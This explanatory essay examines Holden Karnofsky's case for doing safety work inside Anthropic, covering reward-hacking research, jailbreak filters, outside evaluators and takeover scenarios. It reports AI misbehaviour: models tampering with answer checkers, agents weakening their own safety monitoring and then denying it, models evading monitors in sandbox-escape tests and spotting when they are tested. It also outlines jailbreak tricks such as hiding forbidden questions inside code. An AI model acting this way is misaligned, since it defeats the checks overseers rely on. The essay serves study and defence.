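# Holden Karnofsky's 2025 defense of safety work inside Anthropic

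## Karnofsky, the interview and his case for working inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in early 2025 and works there on risks from advanced AI. He cofounded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation (now called Coefficient Giving) that has directed more than $4 billion in grants. He led the foundation for seven years and sat for four years on the board of OpenAI, now one of Anthropic's main rivals.

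Karnofsky advises Anthropic on preparing for advanced AI. Much of his work concerns the company's published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links what its models can do to the protections it will have in place. He also helps plan security and leads threat modeling, which means working out what harm future AI might do and what would prevent it. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and cofounder, and the family has a large financial stake in the company.

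He defended the move in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 4.5-hour interview by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He and the host, Rob Wiblin, recorded it on 25 and 28 July 2025, and 80,000 Hours released it on 30 October. Karnofsky spoke for himself, not Anthropic, and told listeners he was not a neutral party. Wiblin disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest donor.

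Four terms recur in the debate. A frontier AI company trains models among the most capable in the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across intellectual work. Karnofsky uses a measurable stand-in for it, AI that can do AI research as well as people can. Alignment means getting an AI to behave and pursue goals as its developers intend. Misaligned power-seeking means that an AI has unintended goals and tries to gain control to serve them, which is worse than a failure of alignment alone.

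### Three routes open to a competitive company

Karnofsky mainly argues that some ways of lowering the risk from AI are available only to a company that competes at the frontier. A few years earlier, he had doubted that any organization could compete while putting safety first, and thought Anthropic might have to either drop out of contention or act like everyone else. By mid-2025 he judged that Anthropic was competing and putting safety first, but added that this might not last. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, before he joined Anthropic, he had named a successful and careful AI lab as one of four parts of his plan, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security.

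Karnofsky is most excited about making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. Staff at the company try an idea for reducing a risk on a real product, where it breaks in many ways and costs more than expected, and they fix the faults until it costs little. A competitor can then adopt it without losing ground. As precedents he offered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and character training. Both spread through the industry. Critics say they spread because they made AI more useful, and Karnofsky declined to argue the point. This is a problem for his case, because the spread of techniques that help sell products is little evidence that rivals would adopt one that only reduces risk.

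The race to the top works mainly through hiring. If a company's reputation for responsibility helps it recruit, its competitors have a reason to become more responsible too, and they may develop protections that Anthropic never thought of. This works only if safety-minded people favor the more careful employers. Karnofsky's rule of thumb was that eight or nine in ten of them should, while the remaining one or two might do more good at a company with fewer such people.

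A company can inform the world without its rivals' cooperation. If its models are powerful and popular, it can observe how people use them and how the models behave in testing, and publish what it learns. His examples included Clio, an Anthropic system for studying trends in use while protecting customers' privacy. He hoped better evidence would also help governments act, and he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without them. Company practices could serve as prototypes for regulation.

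Wiblin's main doubt was how Anthropic could keep up while bearing the safety tax, meaning the money, staff time and performance a company gives up for a safety measure. Karnofsky answered that talented people join Anthropic because they want to take on that tax, and that having better people gives a company some slack to do so. He also said the tax need not be high. Solar power needed years of subsidized research before it could compete with coal on its own merits, and he thinks safety measures can likewise take heavy work at first and become much less of a burden later. He still called the worry completely legitimate. When Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might eventually take up everything Anthropic had, Karnofsky agreed that this was "a very strong possibility."

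### The cage-free model

Karnofsky's confidence in company-by-company change comes from Open Philanthropy's campaign for cage-free eggs. When the foundation became interested in farm animal welfare, many advocates were staging protests with fake blood, handing out leaflets promoting veganism and hoping for an eventual legal ban on factory farming. The foundation hired Lewis Bollard, who wanted to press corporations directly. Advocates it funded asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and a handful of protesters was often enough to get a pledge. Once some companies had signed, others followed quickly. Karnofsky considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful program.

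Karnofsky put adherence to the pledges at "like 50%, maybe more" and called that pretty good, but he was speaking loosely and referred Wiblin to Bollard for the details. If the true rate is near his figure, a large share of the pledges did not hold on their own, and advocates had to press again. Anyone who copies the model in AI should plan for that second round of pressure.

In his account, the campaigns worked because advocates could request inexpensive changes that helped the animals more than trivially, and because they accepted improvements well short of what they wanted. He thinks both conditions can hold in AI, but he called the model "similar but not identical." AI companies are bigger than the food companies and more willing to ignore protests. More of the work is in devising what to ask for, which animal scientists do in farming. And the pressure would probably come less from pickets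 than from news coverage that changes how employees feel about their employer.

Wiblin raised the hard case of xAI, whose Grok model had recently identified itself as Hitler and produced antisemitic remarks. The press covered it, and xAI went on hiring. Karnofsky answered that some food companies are worse than others too, and that a world in which the leading developers take precautions and the laggards take fewer is still safer than one where nobody does. But a safeguard on one AI model may protect nobody if a would-be attacker can use another company's model instead, whereas a hen outside a cage is better off whatever the next farm does. Karnofsky's answer does not address this difference.

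### From theory to projects with results

Part of Karnofsky's case is that there is now far more to do. He recalled the field around 2016 as frustrating. No AI system was capable enough to be worth studying for dangerous behavior, so alignment researchers theorized, and nearly everyone else tried to raise awareness or build a community. Nobody could tell whether any of it was working, so praise for a colleague's work at Open Philanthropy was just an opinion. He wrote a series of essays arguing that this might be the most important century in history, and titled one of them a call to vigilance because he had no actions to recommend.

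By 2025, models had changed safety research because they cheat on programming tasks, which lets a researcher try a remedy and count how often they cheat afterward. Researchers also build "model organisms," models that they deliberately train to misbehave, and test detection methods and cures on them. Karnofsky calls such projects well-scoped object-level work, meaning that they have a clear goal and a result that shows whether they succeeded. He pointed out that a remedy might only teach a model to hide its cheating, but thought current models too unreliable to hide it well. That is a reason to do the research early, before better models that would hide it well.

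80,000 Hours counted 39 projects in the interview. A large group involves work on the models themselves, such as reducing bad behavior, building model organisms, testing whether an AI can pretend to be less capable than it is, and training AIs to do alignment research or forecasting. Another group involves safeguards around the models. Karnofsky wants filters against misuse, security against theft and sabotage, and ways to stop anyone from planting a backdoor or a secret loyalty in a model during training. He also wants companies to keep enough data to investigate an accident. Many business customers have contracts that require the AI company to delete every interaction, so an AI could cause a disaster and leave no record of what it did.

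Karnofsky's list also includes questions of policy and ethics, such as what instructions an AI should follow when its user and its developer disagree, whether researchers may lie to AIs in experiments, and how to track people's attachments to AI companions. It covers biosecurity too, including stockpiles of better masks. Some of this work lacks the quick feedback he claims. When he described the welfare of AI models as "really tractable," Wiblin asked how anyone could know what sort of time a model was having. Karnofsky replied that people could already work out practical steps, such as letting a model end a conversation, and would later be glad they had. That is a reasonable case for doing the work, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether a model is better off.

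### An example: allowing a model to cheat in training

Karnofsky's favorite example is about reward hacking, in which an AI gets a task scored as done without doing what was wanted. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts any list, and scores the program on five sample lists. The model writes code that just stores the five correct answers. The code passes, and training strengthens whatever led the model to write it. Because the instructions asked for a real program, training has strengthened the model's tendency to do something other than what the developer asked and pass it off as success.

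The developer can instead change only the instructions, telling the model during training that passing the five tests is all that matters. The model may produce the same code and receive the same reward, but because it has followed its instructions, the reward no longer trains it to defy them. When the model goes into use, the developer asks for a program that really works, hoping the model will again do as it is told. Karnofsky said that this "apparently somewhat works."

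Researchers published tests of this technique, called inoculation prompting, soon after he spoke. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behavior. For reward hacking, they rewrote the training prompts to request code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. Across four settings, the models picked up less of the bad behavior and kept most of the skills the training was meant to teach. The prompts that most strongly drew out the bad behavior before training worked best, so developers can use this to choose among candidate prompts in advance.

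*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a test closer to the one Karnofsky described, because it used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the file that checked their answers. They cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculating instruction in place, but cheating almost disappeared once the researchers removed it.

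A less favorable reading of that result is that the models still had the habit of cheating but had tied it to a prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could still behave badly under some system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could miss this. The problem matters beyond bad code because Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in the company's own kind of training can lead to broader misalignment. Inoculation fits Karnofsky's description of a cheap measure very well, since it takes only a few words in a prompt, but it does not fully solve the problem.

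### Testing the cheap-measures route

Constitutional Classifiers offer a fuller test, because Anthropic has published their drawbacks. These filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a "constitution," a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each, and the developers train the filters on those examples. One filter checks the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

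For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype of their filters, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many innocent requests to be practical. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, against 14% for the model without filters. It raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%, a serious expense for a company selling a product on thin margins.

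A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had cut the extra compute drastically. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through a block of computer code, or to have the model use innocent code words for chemicals, so that neither the request nor the answer looked bad alone. To catch this, the team built a filter that assesses each answer together with its request (an "exchange classifier"). This was safer but used 50% more compute. They then put a linear probe in front of it, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe takes very little compute and sends only about 5.5% of traffic on to the exchange classifier.

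| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attacks | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the older filters still added 23.7% to running costs, the final system would add less than 1%. This is a small-scale example of Karnofsky's solar-power story. The other gains are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, but their own comparison puts the older design at 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new design. The breach rates are based on only 13 breaches for the older filters and one for the final system, after about 1,700 hours of attacks. With much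 effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system that had no probe. Both papers come from Anthropic, and Karnofsky gave feedback on the second.

It is much less clear whether rivals copied the idea. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages, with a fast filter that picks out conversations about biology and a more expensive one that examines them. This similarity does not show that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic, since two companies facing the same costs could easily have arrived at the same solution independently. The evidence supports the claim that a frontier company can make a safeguard cheap, but it does not yet show that the safeguard spread from Anthropic to its rivals, which Karnofsky's argument requires.

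### Testing the race to the top

Access for outside evaluators is a better test of whether rivals respond to one another, because the companies acted within weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same in response. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive this access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

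OpenAI's version is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access," looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. They may publicly describe the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and its choice of partners but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's pledge.

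The sequence does not prove that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, although it looks like a race to the top. Both companies had signed a White House accord that committed them to working with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its program as fulfilling that accord. Outside review had also started earlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Altman's quick reply is the best evidence for influence. Nothing in the episode shows that competition for staff, the mechanism Karnofsky relies on, played a part.

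Access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such programs "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely gave its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. This complicates the idea of informing the world from the frontier, because knowledge that is valuable to the public can also be valuable to competitors.

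Karnofsky does not think that everyone who cares about AI safety should work at Anthropic, or that good safety work happens only there, and he praised the work of outside groups like METR and Apollo. He said that a nonprofit can offer neutrality, but that because of his marriage nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, so he gave up less than others would by joining a company. He advised people choosing between jobs of roughly similar promise to go where they would do their best work.

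## His views on timelines and risk, and whether modest measures are enough

Karnofsky thinks humanity is taking far too much risk with AI but will probably avoid disaster. He does not believe that disaster is nearly certain whatever companies do, which would make modest safety measures useless, or that AI is safe by default, which would make them hardly necessary. Such measures are worth years of work only if they can change the outcome.

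### His odds and their conditions

When Wiblin asked how far the world was from a rational response to AGI, Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of it "pretty close to a 0" out of 10. With almost every other technology, he would rather people move fast and deal with problems as they come up, as they did by passing laws against air pollution once it got bad enough. He makes an exception for AI because it could become the second species, after humans, able to transform the world, and because this could happen before anyone has time to react.

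Karnofsky's odds of a good outcome are less clear. In its summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours wrote that he puts roughly 50/50 odds on things going well even if people stay reckless, but he never gives that figure in the transcript. He was more hopeful there, saying "we'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job," which he called a subjective guess. Shortly before, he had said the expectation should be "more than 50/50," but he was then assuming that the responsible side would have most of the resources. The transcript shows only that he thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, which still leaves room for a very large risk of catastrophe.

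Karnofsky gave 50/50 odds of a capabilities explosion, meaning very fast AI progress that begins once AI can do AI research itself. The estimate applies only once AI can match human researchers, mind for mind. He first described the explosion as several years' worth of progress, or more, within 6 to 12 months, and later as "some kind of godlike superhuman intelligence within a year." The second would be a far bigger event and ought to be less likely, so giving both the same odds suggests that the number is rough.

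To explain his uncertainty, he imagined an AI company with a few dozen top researchers that suddenly gains a million fast-working copies of them. Skeptics expect little to change, because the company would have no additional chips for running experiments. Karnofsky pointed out that companies are eager to hire one more top researcher, which would make no sense if chips were all that mattered. A company with endless talent and few chips would also look for research that needs less computing. Still, the amount a company will pay for one extra researcher is weak evidence of the value of the millionth.

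Wiblin also objected that the number of human scientists has grown enormously over 50 years without progress speeding up. Karnofsky agrees that discoveries get harder as a field runs out of easy ones, but he expects AI to add enough researchers to outweigh this.

He gave no date for AGI, mentioning only "very short AI timelines" in passing. He had earlier written on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI able to automate science had a better than 10% chance of arriving within about 15 years and would more likely than not arrive this century. He later told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that it might be 30 years away or only a few. His case depends less on the date than on how fast things change once such AI arrives. In the same interview, he said that if people could adapt to AI as it came, he would be tempted to work on something else.

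### Success without dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has written that humanity is doomed but should at least put up a good fight, which he called death with dignity. Karnofsky reversed the phrase in the title of a 2023 post, *Success without dignity*, which argued that people might handle AI badly and survive anyway. He claimed a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields and communities devoted to that risk hardly grew. In the 2025 interview, he described how this might happen in two phases.

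In the first phase, AI has roughly human abilities. These AIs may have goals their developers never intended, but Karnofsky doesn't think that makes them useless or deadly. Many people would like to rule the world, know that they can't, and settle for following the rules and doing their jobs. He expects fairly simple measures to get useful work out of such AIs. Because companies could run huge numbers of them at high speed, a few months might yield thousands or even millions of person-years of research.

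In the second phase, AI is far more capable than people, and the research from the first phase has to make it safe. Some of that research would be on alignment. AIs might also document the risks so well that governments felt they had to act, find ways for rivals to check that each was keeping its promises, or build something like antivirus software against dangerous AIs. Karnofsky cites COVID-19 as a precedent. He thinks most of the policy response was poor, but a vaccine came quickly and greatly reduced the risk.

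The AI labor that could do this safety research could also produce the capabilities explosion, so the first phase might last only months. The outcome would then depend largely on what companies told their AIs to work on. It would also depend on the AIs being unable or unwilling to sabotage the research, since people would be using systems they don't fully trust to make the next ones trustworthy. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that in some ways he hated the idea of relying on AIs for this work, because it was lazy and left the problem until everything was moving fast.

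One commenter on *Success without dignity* doubted that luck would hold, citing social media and the obesity epidemic as signs that societies are not getting better at cleaning up after new technology. Karnofsky does expect plenty of harm from AI. When Wiblin listed many separate things that could go wrong, Karnofsky answered that someone could have made a similar list before the industrial revolution, and that some of those harms occurred without ending civilization.

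### The memo: worse politics, better technology

About six months before the interview, Karnofsky shared an unpublished memo called "Less Dignity, More Hope." The "less dignity" referred to politics. In 2023, leading researchers and the heads of the top AI companies signed a letter about the risk of extinction, and Britain held an international summit. Since then, he said, even moderate attempts at regulation had met "incredible hostility," and there had been a push to stop American states from regulating AI, with no federal law to replace state laws. Companies have since shown a little more restraint than he feared, as OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training in 2026.

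Karnofsky's hope came from the technology. Older writing about AI, including a TED talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used a chart on which AI rises from the level of a bird to that of a chimp, then a "village idiot", then Einstein. The human levels were so close together that AI seemed bound to pass through them quickly. Karnofsky considers the chart refuted. He thinks AI had clearly passed the village idiot by GPT-4 in 2023, which by his count had given researchers two and a half years to study models capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways but too weak to take over.

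By late 2026 that period had lasted more than three years, but progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that length was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected the pace to drop again in 2026 or 2027.

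Later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's figures on how badly its base models predict unseen text. This error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

It is less clear how much of this comes from AI doing the research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models materially speed up software developers, while early-2025 models had slowed experienced ones down, but METR had doubts about its trial method. In July, METR (2026) cited two self-reported estimates of productivity gains, around 4x and around 2x, both from reports that urged great caution. It added that an AI might solve textbook problems in AI training but be unable to improve the highly optimized methods that frontier companies use. AI can also speed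 researchers up without matching them, so these results do not settle Karnofsky's 50/50 question. But they make it riskier to count on several more years of AI that is easy to study.

### Misaligned, but not seeking power

Karnofsky's other hopeful point in the memo was about training. He thinks a model that only learns to predict the next word has basically no reason to want power, and that reinforcement learning gives it a little more reason because it rewards success at a task. A few years ago he assumed that companies would use reinforcement learning in a very dangerous way. He expected them to tell an AI to make money however it liked, give it a long time, and reward it for the result, so that it learned how effective deceiving people and amassing resources can be.

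Companies got further than Karnofsky expected by training models on short tasks such as coding problems. A model may learn from these to fake a result, but it gets no practice in gathering power first and using it later. He compared such a model to a career software engineer, who may have learned to cheat a little and play office politics but probably isn't trying to take over the world.

Karnofsky separates misalignment, which he thinks is obvious in current models, from misaligned power-seeking. In mid-2025 models cheated on coding tasks, but he knew of none that had tried to put money into an account of its own or set up a copy that nobody could shut down. He thought they were too unreliable to be hiding such attempts. He was not sure this would last, because tasks will probably get longer, companies may eventually train models for open-ended goals, and nobody knows how a habit of cheating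 carries over to other situations.

Incidents in 2026 fit the distinction but make it less comforting. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). Information Age reported that an agent broke into a government health data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026).

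Two other cases bear more directly on Karnofsky's argument. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that switches off monitoring just to finish a job still removes one of the modest measures Karnofsky relies on, though nothing in these cases shows an AI trying to gain control for its own purposes.

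In his memo, Karnofsky had imagined being an AI watched by three other AIs while someone probed the inside of its brain, and thought a takeover would then look "pretty hopeless." He argued that only an AI far above human level could get around all of that. Recent tests suggest that models are getting closer to being able to do so. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. This is evidence of their ability, but not that they would try to escape without being told to.

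Safety tests are also becoming less reliable. In METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor reported in November 2026 that recent models are getting better at distinguishing alignment tests from capability tests, often by detecting that a setting looks fake. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence when the model can detect the test's purpose. Researchers had found little power-seeking, and Karnofsky's inference from that was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now.

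### Whether partial measures help

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reject the idea that a bit more safety reduces risk a bit. They think a highly capable AI will pursue some outcome relentlessly, and will seek control and resources because these help with almost any outcome. If that outcome differs even slightly from what people want, there may be no place for people in it. Soares argued to Karnofsky that AI could not reach human-level intelligence without acquiring power-seeking motives, however short its training tasks.

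On what Karnofsky calls the "logistic success curve," the chance of survival stays near zero through a long series of improvements, then rises sharply once developers pass a threshold. If that is right, a company that does half of what is necessary has gained almost nothing and may not be able to tell. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI safety tests to the casualty counts and sortie rates that American officials tracked in Vietnam, which improved while the United States was losing the war. The comparison is a fair challenge to Karnofsky's enthusiasm for projects with measurable results.

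He answered that he had tried hard to understand the threshold view and failed. He argued that people do useful work without being aligned with the greater good, and that the cleverest people are not noticeably more single-minded. He expects AIs to have a similar mix of drives, perhaps including honesty or some liking for humans. He admits this is harder to say about AI far beyond human level, which might see people as people see ants. His analogy therefore supports the first phase of his scenario much better than the second, but the threshold view is mainly about the second, and evidence from today's models can't settle the dispute.

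Karnofsky said that no argument for partial victories being worthless had ever seemed 50% likely to be right to him. If he is right about that, modest measures keep at least half of their expected value, so he doesn't need to refute those arguments completely. Someone who is 95% sure that partial victories are worthless should care much less about modest measures.

Wiblin also objected that the most reckless developer might decide the outcome. Even if several companies adopted good safeguards, another could rush ahead and build an AI that the rest could not contain. He added that the cage-free comparison has a gap, because an attacker can switch to a less protected model.

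Karnofsky agreed that this would be a serious problem if Anthropic kept its safeguards to itself. But if the leading companies adopted them, most of the world's AIs would be working to keep order and detect the bad ones. He said the side with most of the resources usually wins, and that police generally keep crime in check even though criminals face fewer constraints. Even if a reckless company later had a capabilities explosion, it would face stronger AIs that had gone through one earlier.

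This argument requires the careful companies to be ahead and their AIs to be trustworthy. Karnofsky conceded that "we do have a problem" if the careful companies are not ahead. And if the leading companies train their models in similar ways, they could all miss the same flaw, which would put most of the resources on the wrong side. Wiblin added that recklessness can be an advantage in itself, for example if countries hand military power to AI before they are comfortable doing so because they fear falling behind.

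Whether the least protected company determines everyone's safety also depends on the safeguard, as Karnofsky's example of security shows. If ten companies have equally capable models and three make theirs impossible to steal, a foreign state steals from one of the other seven, so the world gains very little. But if an attacker has planted hidden loyalties in seven of the ten models, the three sound ones are extremely valuable, because customers can switch to them. Karnofsky has therefore come to care more about protecting models from tampering than from theft.

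### How he ranks the threats

Karnofsky ranks threats by asking what would happen if a million more capable minds went to work on something, and whether comparable efforts have done great harm before. He ranks science highest because he thinks humans run the planet by inventing things, so whoever controls AIs that invent, or the AIs themselves, might quickly become more powerful than everyone else. He worries most about automated AI research because it could set off a capabilities explosion and make all the other threats arrive at once. It is also the easiest to track, since AI companies are already trying their hardest to automate their own work.

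Karnofsky ranks human power grabs close behind misaligned AI as a threat. A head of state might use AI to gain a decisive military lead, or someone at an AI company might make the models that run an army secretly loyal to one person. He guesses that this is less likely than an AI takeover, though perhaps not by much, and that it could be worse, because people are more prone than AI to vindictiveness and cruelty. Reducing one threat can increase the other, because concentrating AI in a few hands makes misaligned systems easier to control but also makes a human power grab easier. Partly for this reason, he thinks any one person's work has barely more than a 50% chance of helping the very long-term future.

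Karnofsky also considers bioweapons "pretty high-ranking." They are unusually hard to defend against, and although they have never caused a catastrophe on that scale, natural pandemics have. He fears that AI could give expert knowledge to the kind of person who now commits a school shooting. He ranks mass persuasion low, because political campaigns spend fortunes and change very few votes. He makes an exception for AI companions, since people will do extreme things for someone they feel close to.

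Karnofsky ranked cyberattacks lowest among the risks. He said remote attacks on power and water systems have done little lasting damage, and even Russia's against Ukraine were underwhelming. If attacks got worse, people could take precautions they now skip as a nuisance, such as keeping more systems offline. He thought attacks might become more frequent but that no single one was likely to be catastrophic.

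So far he has been right. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026). No catastrophic attack is publicly known, although a few months is a short test of his forecast. The British agency also found attackers using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to others, so at least in this area, attackers are already using Wiblin's weakest link.

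## The objection that lab careers feed the race

Many critics agree that the safety projects Karnofsky describes are useful. But they object that anyone who works on them at a frontier AI company also strengthens the company, and that a strong, safety-minded company speeds up the whole field. Zarkesh (2026) makes this case in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit around August 2026, partly over doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

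According to Zarkesh, Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build more powerful AI. Its models also helped Chinese developers through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cited an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

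Staff who trust Anthropic more than its rivals have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and Zarkesh thinks this made compromises easier to justify. The company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually saw progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

Critics also say that Anthropic absorbs talent and lends respectability to a reckless project. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that prominent members of that community broke with the company before it went public in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed" and that it did not speak for the community.

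In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behavior that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use up its lead on alignment research, before finishing the capabilities explosion and gambling on one decisive act to secure the future. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. A lead that short would also be a problem for Karnofsky, whose hopeful scenario relies on a few months of safety research by AIs of roughly human ability.

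CA23 concedes that few other plans for lasting safety are fully worked out, and that Anthropic's might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. It also says that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The last two points are close to Karnofsky's case for the company.

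### The prisoner's dilemma

Wiblin told Karnofsky in the 80,000 Hours interview that people anxious about AGI usually picture the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down than if both raced. The table shows how two companies might rank the possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Careful company | Rival in a prisoner's dilemma | Rival as Karnofsky sees it |
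|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the careful company slows | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the rival slows | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies race and end up with their second-worst outcome, so both would gain from an agreement to slow down. But Karnofsky thinks most rivals would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He guessed that some would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. If he is right, a careful company that slows down alone only weakens its own position.

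The dispute matters to Karnofsky because many people consider work at an AI company inherently unethical. He agrees that people like him should hold back when everyone would be better off if they all did, as with littering. Some decision theorists go further and ask what would happen if everyone who reasons alike made the same choice. Karnofsky answers that his choice has little or no correlation with his rivals' choices, so they would not withdraw if he did. He compares the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which nobody would call a failure to cooperate.

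A two-player payoff table leaves out the possibility that some rivals might be willing to slow down together while others were not. An agreement among the willing companies could still gain time if they were well ahead of the rest, so critics don't need to show that every developer secretly wants to stop.

### If every worried person left AI

Karnofsky considers what would happen if everyone who shares his fear of AI avoided AI companies and any work on capabilities. He expects progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. Anthropic's departure would also help them recruit people who want to be at the frontier and win. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but thinks the withdrawal would do harm on balance.

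Karnofsky concedes that people who care about safety speed AI up. He disputes only how much they do so and whether the benefits outweigh it. He says little about pressure on rivals. When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would slow down at all if Anthropic dropped out, Karnofsky answered that most of the effect would come from fewer people working on capabilities.

That answer fits poorly with the race to the top, which depends on rivals responding to Anthropic. If they compete with it on safety to attract staff, they probably compete on speed as well. Karnofsky could reply that rivals can adopt some safeguards with little sacrifice, while slowing down could lose them the race. That would explain why they might copy Anthropic's filters and ignore its pauses, but not why they would keep the same pace if Anthropic sped up.

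Wiblin suggested that the prisoner's dilemma may once have described the AI race. In 2019, he said, OpenAI and DeepMind had few competitors, Anthropic joined them in 2021, and the leaders of all three were more worried than the industry is now. Karnofsky partly agreed. He said that withdrawing ten years ago would have slowed AI more than it would now, but still only moderately, because others would soon have noticed what AI could do. The extra time would also have been less useful, because people had few ways to use it.

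This is a better defense of joining Anthropic in 2025 than of founding it in 2021. But if time is more valuable now because safety researchers can finally use it, any acceleration Anthropic causes now does more harm than it would have earlier.

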